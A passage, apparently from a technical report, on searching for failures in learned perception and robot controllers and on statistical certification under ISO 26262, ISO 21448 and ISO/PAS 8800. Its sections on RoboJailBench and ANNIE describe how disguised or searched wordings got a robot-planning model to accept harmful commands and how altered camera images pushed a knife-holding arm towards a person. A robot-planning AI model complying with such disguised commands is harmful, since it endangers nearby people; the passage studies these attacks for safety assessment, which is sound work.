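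Full code coverage does not prove an ordinary program correct, but a programmer can read an uncovered line and work out which test to add. This is usually not possible with a neuron that no test activates.

### Fault injection looks for something broken

Testers can inject faults into a neural network, and Salay and colleagues mention breaking its links or changing its weights at random. This shows whether the machine copes with corrupted memory. But when a car brakes for a bridge's shadow, nothing is broken, so there is no fault for such a test to imitate.

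Salay and colleagues nevertheless argue that the analysis of failures need not change. Whatever went wrong in training, the result is an incorrect output for some input, which is also how most software fails. An engineer can therefore inject the incorrect output directly, for example by deleting a pedestrian from the detector's results for half a second and checking whether the car still stops in time. This test is useful even when nobody knows why the detector might fail. It shows how serious a miss would be, but not which inputs cause one or how often those inputs occur.

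ISO 21448 lists injecting potential triggering conditions among its test measures. For example, a tester might add glare to a camera image and see whether the car still brakes. Someone has to suspect glare first, so the method is better at confirming suspected failures than at finding unknown ones.

Some diagnostics can detect a failure even when no part is broken. Salay and colleagues suggest running two pedestrian recognisers with different designs and training data, and treating disagreement between them as a sign of a possible failure. This catches a mistake if only one recogniser makes it, but not if both do.

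### Failure rates for parts do not describe repeatable failures

A hardware failure rate describes parts that break at random, but a network that misreads a particular sign with a patch on it will misread it every time it receives the same image. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* that ISO 26262 sets no failure-rate target for software.

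Even a repeatable failure has a rate, which depends on how often its triggering conditions occur in use. BMW used this idea for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and illustrates it with a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. Allowing for the small sample, their estimated chances of a miss are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about one in 90,000. Testing the whole car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate.

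A rate does exist, as the objection says, but this estimate depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 stands in heavy spray that blinds both the camera and the lidar. The chance of a double miss is then at least 10⁻⁴, about nine times the estimate. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and in their full method they examine how failures depend on one another. A failure search is one way to find a shared cause such as the spray.

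Independence between frames from a single camera is just as important. As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera captures the sign in many frames. If the detector had an independent 5 percent chance of missing the sign in each of ten frames, it would miss the sign in all ten about once in 10 trillion approaches. A patch that works from every angle makes the detector miss the sign in all ten frames on every approach.

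### The chance that a random test hits a failure

Suppose the inputs that cause a dangerous failure make up a share p of the operational profile, and testers draw n inputs independently from that profile. The chance that every test misses the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one test finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million and n is 10,000, that chance is about 1 percent.

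| Random tests | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

If a delivery robot fails in one of every million situations, its developer has a 99 percent chance of running 10,000 tests without seeing the failure. A fleet of 10,000 of these robots, each handling 1,000 situations a day, would fail this way ten times a day on average.

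Testers who deliberately pick difficult cases have a better chance of finding a failure than the formula gives. But if all the test images come from one summer, there is no chance of finding a failure that occurs only in snow.

Fixing the failures that random tests find may not help much either. Suppose a robot has 1,000 separate weaknesses, each triggered by one input in a million. It then fails on one input in 1,000, so 10,000 random tests reveal about ten failures, nearly all with different causes. If the developer fixes every one, about 990 weaknesses remain and the failure rate falls by only 1 percent. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this as a heavy tail of triggering events, and warns that finding enough of them to be confident of safety may cost more than any developer can afford.

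### Gap analyses of ISO 26262

The 2017 analysis by Salay and colleagues also measured, in a very simplified way, the gap between ISO 26262 and machine learning. About 40 percent of the standard's 34 techniques for individual software units did not apply to learned components. That figure is a poor guide to how many failures tests miss, because it includes coding rules such as never using one variable name for two purposes. A network has no variable names, so losing that rule does no harm.

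Their recommendations have held up better than the percentage. They asked ISO to relax the demand for a complete specification where none is possible, and to require partial specifications and explicit training data requirements instead. They also advised against end-to-end networks, which have no separate units to specify and test. That advice would now count against a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model.

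Salay and colleagues worked from the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, but later authors reached similar conclusions. In *Organization of machine learning based product development* (2019), Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues found that the standard's requirements do not cover properties specific to machine learning. In 2025, Scholz and colleagues found that the standard still does not address failures caused by inadequate training data.

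ISO has since published its own gap analysis as Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800. The annex is informative, so it gives guidance but adds no requirements. The main text adopts some of what the researchers asked for. Developers must write requirements for their datasets and trace them to safety requirements, as Hawkins does for the stop-sign detector. They must also verify the AI system to provide confidence that it has no unintended functions. But ISO acknowledges in the introduction that it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because uses of AI vary widely and the technology is changing fast. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore does more to close the gap in specifications and data than to specify how thoroughly a developer must search for failures.

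### Whether engineers already search for failures

The main objection to this argument is that it covers only part of current practice. ISO 21448 already requires car makers to deal with unknown hazardous scenarios, and ISO 26262 requires unit tests to demonstrate robustness. Fuzzing, in which a program feeds software large numbers of random or malformed inputs, is decades old.

Under ISO 21448, developers search systematically for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions before they begin road tests for unknown scenarios, according to the clause-by-clause summary in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have also developed many ways to generate scenarios. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) reviews 159 articles on the subject. Some techniques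 use optimisation, for instance by rearranging traffic to leave the car as little drivable space as possible.

Car makers check more than the requirements they have already written, but ISO 21448 leaves open which search method to use, how long to search and what to do with the results. Robot makers, whose products are outside the standard's scope, come closer to checking only the requirements they have already written.

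Birkemeyer and colleagues note that ISO 21448 suggests 16 ways to evaluate the remaining risk, but specifies neither how to generate scenarios nor how to judge whether a set of scenarios is good enough. They conclude that none of the existing techniques fully meets the standard's requirements. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues add, in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), that the standard's mandatory statements are few and abstract. One developer could run an optimiser through millions of simulated approaches to a stop sign, and another could rely on expert workshops and long drives. Both might conform, but the second would be very unlikely to discover an adversarial patch.

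The amount of searching required is also unsettled. ISO's example of a validation target is an endurance run of "Y" hours without hazardous behaviour, and the developer has to choose Y. ISO's 2019 version asked developers to reduce unknown unsafe situations "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort", according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). Betschinske and colleagues find no wide agreement on how much testing is necessary.

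An annex to ISO 21448 shows how to calculate a test duration from a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour. The calculation assumes that hazardous events occur independently and at a constant average rate, which is a reasonable approximation for a fleet in ordinary traffic. The assumption does not fit a search that uses each result to choose the next test. A developer who searches for a week and finds nothing cannot use those hours in the calculation, even though the week may have revealed more than a year of driving would.

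The acceptance rule determines what happens when a search finds a failure. Under ISO 26262, engineers are supposed to resolve every error they identify. Werling and colleagues consider this unworkable for perception, because intensive testing will always find a case where the system misses a pedestrian. ISO 21448 is more flexible. Putze and colleagues explain that it requires the remaining risk to be below the acceptance criterion and allows no known scenario to pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users.

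Applying that rule to a neural network that reads camera images requires converting a limit on accidents for the whole car into a limit on misread images. Werling and colleagues find ISO 21448 vague about this conversion for cars at Level 3 and above, and they note that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes it has already been done. BMW developed its own simulation-based method. An assessor who learns that a car misreads one stop sign in a million therefore cannot look up whether that is acceptable. The standards also don't settle whether ten such failures, each with a different cause, should prevent certification when one would not.

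## How failure searches work and what they have found

Random testing rarely finds a failure that occurs once in a million situations, because it doesn't use earlier results to choose the next test. A failure search sets up a scene, runs the system, scores how close the run came to harm, and uses the score to choose the next scene. If a car stops 20 centimetres short of a pedestrian, a conventional test records a pass, but a failure search might next try a slightly faster car or a slightly later pedestrian, which could end in a collision.

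Searches like this have made robots and driving systems fail often, mostly in simulation. How much these failures should worry a certifier depends on what the researchers counted as a failure, whether they also happen on real hardware, and what else in a finished product would prevent harm.

### A search on an emergency brake

In *OpenSBT*, Sorokin, Munaro and Safin (2023) apply the loop to automatic emergency braking. OpenSBT is an open-source testing program from the German research institute fortiss, which tried it with engineers at the car-parts maker DENSO. In the example scene, a car is driving along a straight road when a hidden pedestrian steps out in front of it. Three numbers define each version of the scene: the car's speed (1 to 22 metres per second), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 3 metres per second) and the distance between them when the pedestrian starts walking (up to 60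 metres).

After each simulated run, the program records the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, and the car's speed at that moment. The search looks for a small distance and a high speed, but these aims can conflict. A car that passes one metre away at 15 metres per second is faster but less close than one that passes half a metre away at 5, so neither run is clearly worse. The search algorithm, NSGA-II, can keep both. It works on a population of scenes, for example 50 at a time, favours those that no other scene beats on both scores, and makes new ones by mixing and slightly changing their numbers. A run counts as a failure only if the distance is zero and the car is still moving.

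When the time runs out, the method fits a decision tree to find simple conditions that separate the failures from the other runs. In the published example, the tree picked out car speeds below 8.33 metres per second (30 kilometres per hour). A developer can use such a condition to debug the brake or narrow the operational design domain.

DENSO engineers have used the program to compare several search algorithms on an emergency brake. In *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (2023), Sorokin and colleagues describe using the program on an automated valet parking system, where it picks critical scenes from a database covering the system's operational design domain. They explain how to run a search but give no failure counts and no comparison with randomly chosen scenes, so the paper is not evidence that searching beats random testing.

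Such a search sometimes produces collisions that no brake could prevent. A car travelling at 22 metres per second that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs about 30 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time if the search puts a pedestrian in the lane 15 metres ahead. Somebody has to remove these cases before using the results to judge the product.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

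Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system could fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes the method and applies it to a prototype system that warns aircraft of impending collisions. The tester needs a simulator and a model of the disturbances that can occur at each moment, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's change of pace, but does not need to know the system's inner workings.

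If the disturbances at successive steps, x₁, x₂, …, x_T, are independent, the probability of the whole sequence is p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T). The search looks for the most probable sequence that ends in a failure. Multiplying many small numbers is awkward, so the program adds their logarithms. Suppose one crash requires two disturbances that each have a probability of 1 in 10, and another requires one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. In base-10 logarithms, the first sequence scores −2 and the second −3, so the search selects the crash with the two more common disturbances.

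The program usually learns which disturbances to choose by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward. The reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, and a large penalty is subtracted if the run ends without a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends the method to cars. In that study, deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose disturbances, found likelier failures, and found them more efficiently, than Monte Carlo tree search, an older method that samples a branching tree of possible choices.

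A variant compares two versions of a system and looks for failures that occur in only one of them. This suits regression testing, because a developer who has retrained a network needs to know which cases the new version fails that the old one handled.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to produce crashes the car could not have avoided and to repeat the same types of crash, a weakness that matters for certification. When they built knowledge about driving into the search, it found a larger and more varied set of failures.

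The ranking also depends on the disturbance model. If the developers underestimate how often low sun dazzles the camera, a crash caused by glare will look less likely than it is. With a sound model, the method is well suited to looking for operational adversarial examples because it favors likely failures. The probability of any one path to a crash is still much lower than the total probability of the crash, since many other paths may lead to it.

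### Searching for many different failures

A developer learns little from a hundred variants of one crash. Quality-diversity search therefore keeps an archive, a grid with one cell for each kind of scene, and stores the worst example so far in each cell. A new scene is added if its cell is empty or if it is worse than the scene stored there. The search tries to maximise the total severity across all cells, so finding the same failure twice adds nothing.

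*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Q-DEG, a search of this kind for vision-language-action models (VLAs). Q-DEG describes each scene with 25 numbers, including the positions of the objects, the camera and the lamp, and the colour of the table. If a change would make the scene stop matching the instruction, for instance by moving "the bowl next to the plate" away from the plate, the program moves the objects back just far enough to match it again.

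The robot then attempts the task four times. The scene's score is the share of attempts that fail, or zero if all four fail. This exception keeps out scenes that may be impossible and ensures that the team has some successful attempts to retrain the model on. The program assigns the scene to a cell according to the network's internal activity at the start of the attempt. This assumes that scenes the network represents differently will lead to different behaviour. The program reduces that activity to two numbers, which capture only about half of the variation, so quite different scenes can still share a cell.

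Each cell has a threshold that steers the search. It starts at zero and rises as failures accumulate in the cell. A scene's reward is its score minus the current threshold. If the first scene found in a cell fails in three of its four attempts, it scores 0.75 and receives the full 0.75 as its reward. The threshold then moves a tenth of the way towards that score, to 0.075. The next scene with the same score in that cell receives 0.675, and the one after that about 0.61. As the rewards shrink, the search gradually shifts away from failures it has already found many times.

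The team tested three VLAs on ten simulated pick-and-place tasks. Each search could use 3,200 attempts, or four attempts at each of 800 scenes. The team compared Q-DEG with random variation around the normal scene arrangement and with an ordinary optimiser that looked only for a high failure rate. All three methods found hundreds of scenes in which the robot sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. Q-DEG's scenes were the most varied. It found about as many such scenes as the optimiser on two of the models, and more on π₀.₅, the most robust model.

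The table shows how often the original models completed the task in scenes that the team had set aside for evaluation.

| Scenes | π₀-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal arrangement | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Found by random variation | 29% | 56% | 77% |
| Found by ordinary optimisation | 28% | 46% | 55% |
| Found by Q-DEG | 55% | 47% | 38% |

The team kept only scenes in which the robot had already failed at least once, so these figures are not success rates for typical kitchens. The figures suggest that searching matters more as models improve. Random variation was enough to expose failures in π₀-FAST, but the scenes it found for π₀.₅ were much easier than the ones Q-DEG found.

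The count of scenes depends heavily on the scoring rule. When the team drew all 25 numbers at random from their full permitted ranges, π₀-FAST failed so consistently that no scene qualified. A certifier comparing the methods by that count alone would conclude that wide random testing had found nothing wrong with π₀-FAST.

Retraining π₀.₅ on its own successful attempts raised its success rate in Q-DEG's evaluation scenes from 38 to 82 percent. Its success rate in the normal arrangement fell from 98.4 to 95.6 percent, so a developer who repairs a model this way also has to repeat the ordinary tests.

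### Changing the shape of an object

Q-DEG moves objects but does not reshape them. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, searched for slightly deformed objects, much like the misshapen mug described earlier, that make a robot fail. Their program holds some points on the object's surface fixed, shifts others, and smoothly bends the surface in between. It simulates the robot handling each new shape, keeps the shapes on which the robot succeeds least often, and alters a few of their points at random to produce the next batch. One search tries hundreds of shapes.

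The largest comparison used a grasping program and 22 household objects. The search lowered the success rate by an average of 76 percent, which would take a robot from 80 successes in 100 attempts to about 19. Random shape changes at the same kinds of points lowered it by 65 percent. When the team allowed only small shifts, the search still lowered it by 58 percent. Similar searches also caused failures in programs that opened drawers and inserted plugs.

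The result for random changes is at least as important as the result for the search, because it means many of these failures were common enough for a developer to find by testing ordinary random variations in shape. The usual benchmarks, however, test a fixed set of objects.

These results all concern task failure. As with the mug, the danger of a failure depends on what the robot is holding and who is nearby, so a certifier would need a separate test of what happens after the grasp slips.

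### Placing a hazard in the robot's way

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for hazardous behaviour. It adds one object, such as a knife or something fragile, to a simulated scene that the robot normally handles well, and leaves the instruction unchanged. It records where the gripper travels, closes and moves back and forth during a normal run, then places the object in one of those areas, since a robot tends to ignore objects elsewhere.

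After each run, the program finds where the gripper came closest to the object, or where it closed nearest to the object, and moves the object about a centimetre towards that point. If the move would make two objects overlap, the program halves the distance. The search stops at the first violation or after ten rounds. Violations include single events such as a collision, repeated events such as knocking something many times, and sequences in which one event makes a later one dangerous.

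Across six vision-language-action models (VLAs), the search produced the intended violation in 64.9 percent (OpenVLA) to 95.5 percent (π₀.₅) of trials. In the starting scenes, before the program had moved anything, 38.7 to 57.0 percent of single runs ended in a violation. Those rates don't represent ordinary use either, because the researchers had already put the object where it was likely to cause trouble.

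Part of the rise probably comes from repetition. A ten-round search runs the robot up to ten times, and the robot can behave differently each time. With five attempts at each starting scene, 49.0 to 82.6 percent of scenes produced at least one violation. When the team replayed the scenes that the search had tuned for π₀.₅, 59.3 percent of single runs on that model ended in a violation, compared with 57.0 percent before tuning. Tuning raised the rate more on most of the other models, but an assessor should ask for the replay rate as well as the headline figure, because it is closer to what a user would experience in the same scene.

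More capable models violated safety requirements more often. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, completed 97.1 percent of normal tasks, compared with 76.5 percent for OpenVLA, but its violation rate was 90.5 percent, compared with 64.9 percent. A likely reason is that a weak robot often fails before it reaches the hazard. Most of the unsafe runs happened while the robot was working on its task, and it had stopped functioning sensibly in only a few of them. An acceptance test that measures only task success could therefore favour the less safe robot.

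RedVLA's four hazard categories are damage to resources, misuse of dangerous items, damage to the robot and harm to the environment. None of them measures injury to a person. A robot that grasps a knife instead of a cup creates a hazard, but whether it hurts anyone depends on what it does next and who is nearby.

### Attacks that aim at people

*ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of danger from ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The paper calls a violation critical if a robot with a dangerous tool comes too close to a person, dangerous if the robot moves too fast or lets go of an object too early near a person, and risky if the robot hits an object it should not touch.

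ANNIE alters the camera images before they reach the robot's network, rather than rearranging the scene. At each moment, a separate model, trained on about 240 demonstrations of each task, outputs the direction in which to push the arm off course. A standard method then uses the network's gradients to compute a small change to the image that pushes the arm that way. ANNIE attacked two fairly small networks, ACT and Baku, in nine simulated tasks with 20 test runs each.

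The attack caused the intended violation in 10 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the task and the network. The paper's summary gives average rates of 52 percent for critical violations, 67 percent for dangerous ones and 50 percent for risky ones, but the individual task results average about 72, 52 and 50 percent. The summary therefore understates the rate for critical violations, the most serious category, and overstates the rate for dangerous ones.

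The attack succeeded in 10 percent of runs when its direction was chosen at random, in 30 percent when it always pushed the arm towards the person, and in 50 percent when the trained model steered it. When the attacker could not see inside ACT's network and had to practise on a substitute, the attack succeeded in only 10 percent of runs.

The strong version requires the attacker to have the network itself and to control its camera images, for example through a tampered camera or an unprotected connection to a cloud server. Ordinary security measures can protect both. ANNIE is therefore weaker evidence about accidental failures than Q-DEG or RedVLA, whose scenes anyone could create by moving objects around. The researchers also attacked the networks alone, without safety functions such as the monitored stop described in ISO/TS 15066, which halts the robot when a person enters its workspace.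 If that stop uses its own sensors, altered camera images cannot switch it off.

### Searching with words

Red teaming a language model follows the same loop, with prompts in place of scenes. A tester or a second language model proposes a prompt, the target responds, a judge scores how close the response came to the forbidden behaviour, and the proposer revises the prompt. The judge is usually a language model too, so a search can try many prompts without human help.

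*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared four published attacks on models that plan a robot's or vehicle's actions. It used 590 still images, each paired with a harmful command and a harmless one that the machine in the picture could carry out. The model only had to accept or refuse. The main target was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for planning robot tasks.

With no attack, the model accepted about 12 percent of the harmful commands and 98 percent of the harmless ones. The strongest attack, which disguises what a command would do, raised acceptance of harmful commands to an average of about 76 percent, ranging from 29 to 99 percent across the six image collections. RoboPAIR, which searches automatically for an effective wording, averaged about 57 percent. The two remaining attacks averaged about 22 and 9 percent, so the weakest did no better than giving the harmful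 command directly. The paper does not state how many attempts RoboPAIR used, so it is hard to judge how much effort an attacker would need.

Before an accepted command can injure anyone, the model's plan has to become movements that the robot is able to perform. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of 58 attacks, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend reporting separate success rates for corrupting the plan and for producing the physical result. RoboJailBench measures an earlier step, whether the model agrees to try. Some of its 18 categories, such as theft and hateful conduct, also have little to do with functional safety.

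### From simulation to hardware

Everything reported so far comes from simulators or still images. Liu and colleagues found that a large fraction of the attacks they surveyed had been tested mainly in simulation, and they warn that simulators often idealise vision, movement, communication delays and the behaviour of safety stops. A simulator with clean images may miss a failure that real sensor noise would cause, while one that models friction badly may produce a failure that no real gripper would have. OpenSBT works with more than one simulator, so testers can at least check whether a failure depends on the simulator they chose.

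The best evidence that robot failures found in simulation also occur in the real world comes from the shape search. Goel and colleagues 3D-printed two of the altered plugs and had a real arm try to insert each one 40 times. The arm succeeded in 90 percent of trials with the normal plug, but in only 22.5 and 55 percent with the altered plugs. The simulator had predicted 25 and 45 percent for the altered plugs, and with only 40 trials of each, chance could explain both differences between the predicted and observed rates. On a second arm, grasping success fell from 80 to 30 percent for an altered mustard bottle and from 90 to 35 percent for an altered screwdriver, with 20 trials of each altered object.

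The printed objects were the ones the search had found, so this tests transfer directly, but with only four shapes. The researchers caution that other tasks and objects may not transfer as well. After they retrained the plug-inserting program in simulation on the altered shapes, the real arm succeeded in 90 and 82.5 percent of trials with them.

The other physical tests support narrower conclusions:

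| Study | What ran on a real robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | π₀ and π₀.₅, with a knife and cups that the team had placed by hand | Violations in more than 80% of trials |
| Huang and colleagues | Movements computed from altered recordings, replayed on an arm holding a knife | The arm approached a person in 4 of 10 trials |
| Zhao, Chen and colleagues | Models retrained on the failures found in simulation | Better aim at the correct bowl than the models retrained by other methods |
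| Yeke and colleagues | Nothing | None |

The RedVLA test showed that a real robot will pick up a knife lying on the object it was told to fetch. The robots completed more than 90 percent of the same tasks when no hazard was present. The team did not reproduce the positions found by the search, so the test does not show that those positions would cause the same failure outside the simulator. The result is still worrying because setting up the scene did not require a search.

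In ANNIE's physical test, the arm replayed movements that the researchers had computed beforehand, so it could not react to new images. In a live attack, the network might correct itself, or each error might make the next image more misleading. The four approaches in ten trials show that the arm can carry out the dangerous movement, but they do not give a reliable estimate of how often a live attack would succeed.

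The Q-DEG team tested the repair on a real arm. Each model attempted two bowl-finding tasks 20 times each, and an attempt succeeded if the arm moved its gripper around the rim of the correct bowl. The improvement suggests that the simulated failures were related to real ones, but nobody tested the real arm in the scenes the search had found.

Liu and colleagues list physical tests of verbal attacks from both RoboPAIR and BadRobot, the source of the other three attacks in RoboJailBench. A robot has therefore acted on such commands at least some of the time, but RoboJailBench's acceptance rates do not measure how often this happens.

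Testing dangerous behaviour on real hardware is itself hazardous. Liu and colleagues propose starting in simulators, moving to realistic sensor data and then testing a complete robot, with cages, low speeds, soft targets and an independent emergency stop. These precautions limit what the last stage can measure, because an arm moving slowly towards a foam dummy may behave differently from one at full speed, and the emergency stop may halt the arm before the failure fully develops.

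### Published attacks on commercial cars

A research model normally runs alone, but a product surrounds its network with other software that can make an attack much less effective. The clearest evidence of this comes from traffic signs.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The researchers printed altered speed-limit signs, designed without access to the car's software, that consistently fooled the car in real driving. Tests of this kind covered a single model of car, so they did not show whether other cars had the same weakness.

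In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from best-selling brands in the United States against published attacks that use stickers to make a stop sign or a 25 mph sign undetectable. They first checked their reproductions of the attacks on the research models used in the original papers. The reproductions succeeded 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 percent of the time, about as well as the originals or better.

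The commercial cars were much harder to fool. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and research model, 28 had no effect and two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67 percent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent for attacks moved from one model to another. For one of the two combinations that worked, the original paper had reported a success rate below 20 percent, so a low rate on research models did not mean that a particular car was safe.

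Wang and colleagues traced much of the difference to how the cars store detected signs. Once one of these systems detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car has passed the sign. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90 percent chance of working at each. The chance that the sign stays hidden is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

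The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that is not there, because one false detection is enough. A fake sign with a 10 percent chance of being detected at each of ten moments would succeed about 65 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues prove that, with this kind of memory, hiding a sign is never easier than faking one. When they recalculated the success rates of earlier hiding attacks to account for the memory, some rates reported as 50 to 90 percent fell to 6.6 percent or less, even when the attacker had full access to the network.

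The design thus protects against missed signs but increases exposure to false ones. A false stop sign could make an automated car brake hard in front of a lorry. The tests on the four commercial cars covered only hidden signs, so an assessor could not conclude from them that the same cars would resist fake signs.

The team counted an attack in these tests as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, even though no accident occurred. For this failure to cause harm in a car with a human driver, the driver would also have to overlook the sign, which is still plainly visible to people, whereas a self-driving car has no driver as a backup.

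The 28 failed combinations are also weak evidence of what a search aimed at a specific car would find. Wang and colleagues designed the stickers on publicly available models and did not refine them using a car's responses, the step that makes a failure search effective. They chose this method because commercial systems are closed to outsiders. The manufacturer has the network, the software around it and a test track, so it can run the search that outsiders could not.

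## From a found failure to a failure rate

A found failure proves that at least one dangerous input exists, but not how often that input will occur in use, because the search picked it for being dangerous. Suppose one search finds 200 failures in a delivery robot and another finds 20 in its competitor. If the 200 all involve hailstorms and the 20 involve wet pavements, the competitor is probably the more dangerous machine. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that even a car developer who has covered every scenario on a list does not know the probability of a crash in a random scenario.

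An assessor who works with integrity levels needs that probability. Testers can measure it directly by drawing test inputs with the same frequency as they occur in use, or they can test the dangerous inputs more often and correct the result for the oversampling.

### Testing without a failure

A machine with a failure rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests drawn from the operational profile. If it passes them all, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent, which is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this 3/n rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. After 50 operations without a particular complication, the upper bound on its rate is still about 6 percent.

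To show that a robot fails in fewer than one in a million situations, testers need about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, so testers need about 4.7 million tests.

One in a million is also not a demanding target. At that rate, a robot that handles 100 situations an hour would fail once every 10,000 hours. If every failure were dangerous, that would be ten times the highest rate SIL 1 allows. SIL 2 would require fewer than one failure in 100 million situations, and showing that would take about 300 million passes with no failures.

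This method's advantage is that nobody has to know where the failures are. Its main practical weakness, apart from the cost, is that retraining the network strictly speaking resets the count to zero, because the new version may fail on different inputs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes statistical methods that give a new version some credit for its predecessor's record, but the assessor needs a reason to believe the change was an improvement.

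### Weighting the results of a search

Importance sampling lets testers concentrate on dangerous inputs and still estimate the failure rate in use. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in use and q(x) its probability in the test. Let f(x) be 1 if the machine fails on x and 0 if it passes. The failure rate in use is the sum of f(x)p(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

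Σ f(x) p(x) = Σ f(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × q(x)

The right-hand side is the average of f(x) × p(x)/q(x) when the inputs come from the test distribution q. Testers can therefore estimate this average by drawing N inputs from q, adding up the weights p(x)/q(x) of those that cause failures, and dividing by N. The test distribution must give every input that could cause a failure in use some chance of appearing.

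Suppose a search has shown that a delivery robot often fails in heavy spray at dusk, which makes up 1 in 100,000 of the situations it meets. Testers run 1,000 tests, 500 drawn from this region in the proportions in which its situations occur, and 500 from ordinary use. The robot fails 200 of the tests in the region and none of the ordinary ones. Each failure is weighted by the region's share of real situations divided by its share of the tests, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The 200 weights add up to 0.004, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated failure rate of 4 in a million. Multiplying the 40 percent failure rate in the region by the region's probability of 1 in 100,000 gives the same answer.

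Ordinary random testing would need about 50 million tests to produce 200 failures at a rate of four in a million. The 500 tests in the region put its contribution to the failure rate between about 3.6 and 4.4 in a million, allowing for sampling error.

That range does not account for failures in the rest of the robot's work. The only evidence from outside the region is about 500 passes, so by the 3/n rule the failure rate there could be as high as 0.6 percent, 1,500 times the estimate. If one of the ordinary tests had failed, it would have had a weight of 2 and raised the estimated rate from 4 in a million to about 2 in a thousand. An assessor should therefore ask for an upper bound as well as the estimate.

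### An upper bound for targeted tests

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, combine a search, importance sampling and an upper bound. The team includes a researcher from DNV, a Norwegian assurance company. They start with a set of conditions from which a controller is supposed to keep the system safe, such as the speeds and distances at which a following car can still stop. Engineers usually calculate such a set from a simplified model, so it may contain conditions that lead to failure in a more realistic one. The procedure estimates how often that happens:

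1. **Find the risky region.** The program simulates selected starting conditions and fits a surrogate model to the results. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts whether an untested condition will fail and how uncertain that prediction is. Most new tests go to uncertain points near the predicted boundary between passing and failing, and the rest go to random points in case the surrogate has overlooked something.
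2. **Enclose it.** The program draws a simple shape with flat sides around the predicted failures.
3. **Mix the tests.** It draws a share α of the final tests evenly from the shape and the rest from the distribution expected in use. This limits every weight to at most 1/(1 − α).
4. **Calculate the bound.** It weights the failures and adds a margin for sampling error.

With confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

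Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z̄ is the average weighted result, V is the variance of those results, W is the largest possible weight, 1/(1 − α), and N is the number of final tests.

The search only determines the shape of the mixture, which is then fixed. The bound assumes independent tests, so it is calculated from new tests drawn independently from that mixture and not from the search results.

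Good targeting reduces the variance V. In the ideal case, the margin then shrinks as 1/N, rather than as 1/√N in ordinary random testing, so running 100 times as many tests would cut the margin by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

The team first tried the method on adaptive cruise control. They calculated the safe set for a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated one that brakes at only 3. Collisions occurred in a small region at the edge of the set. For reference, they estimated the true failure rate from 100 million random simulations, which gave 0.845 percent. The margin of the new bound shrank at close to the ideal speed, and the choice of α made little difference.

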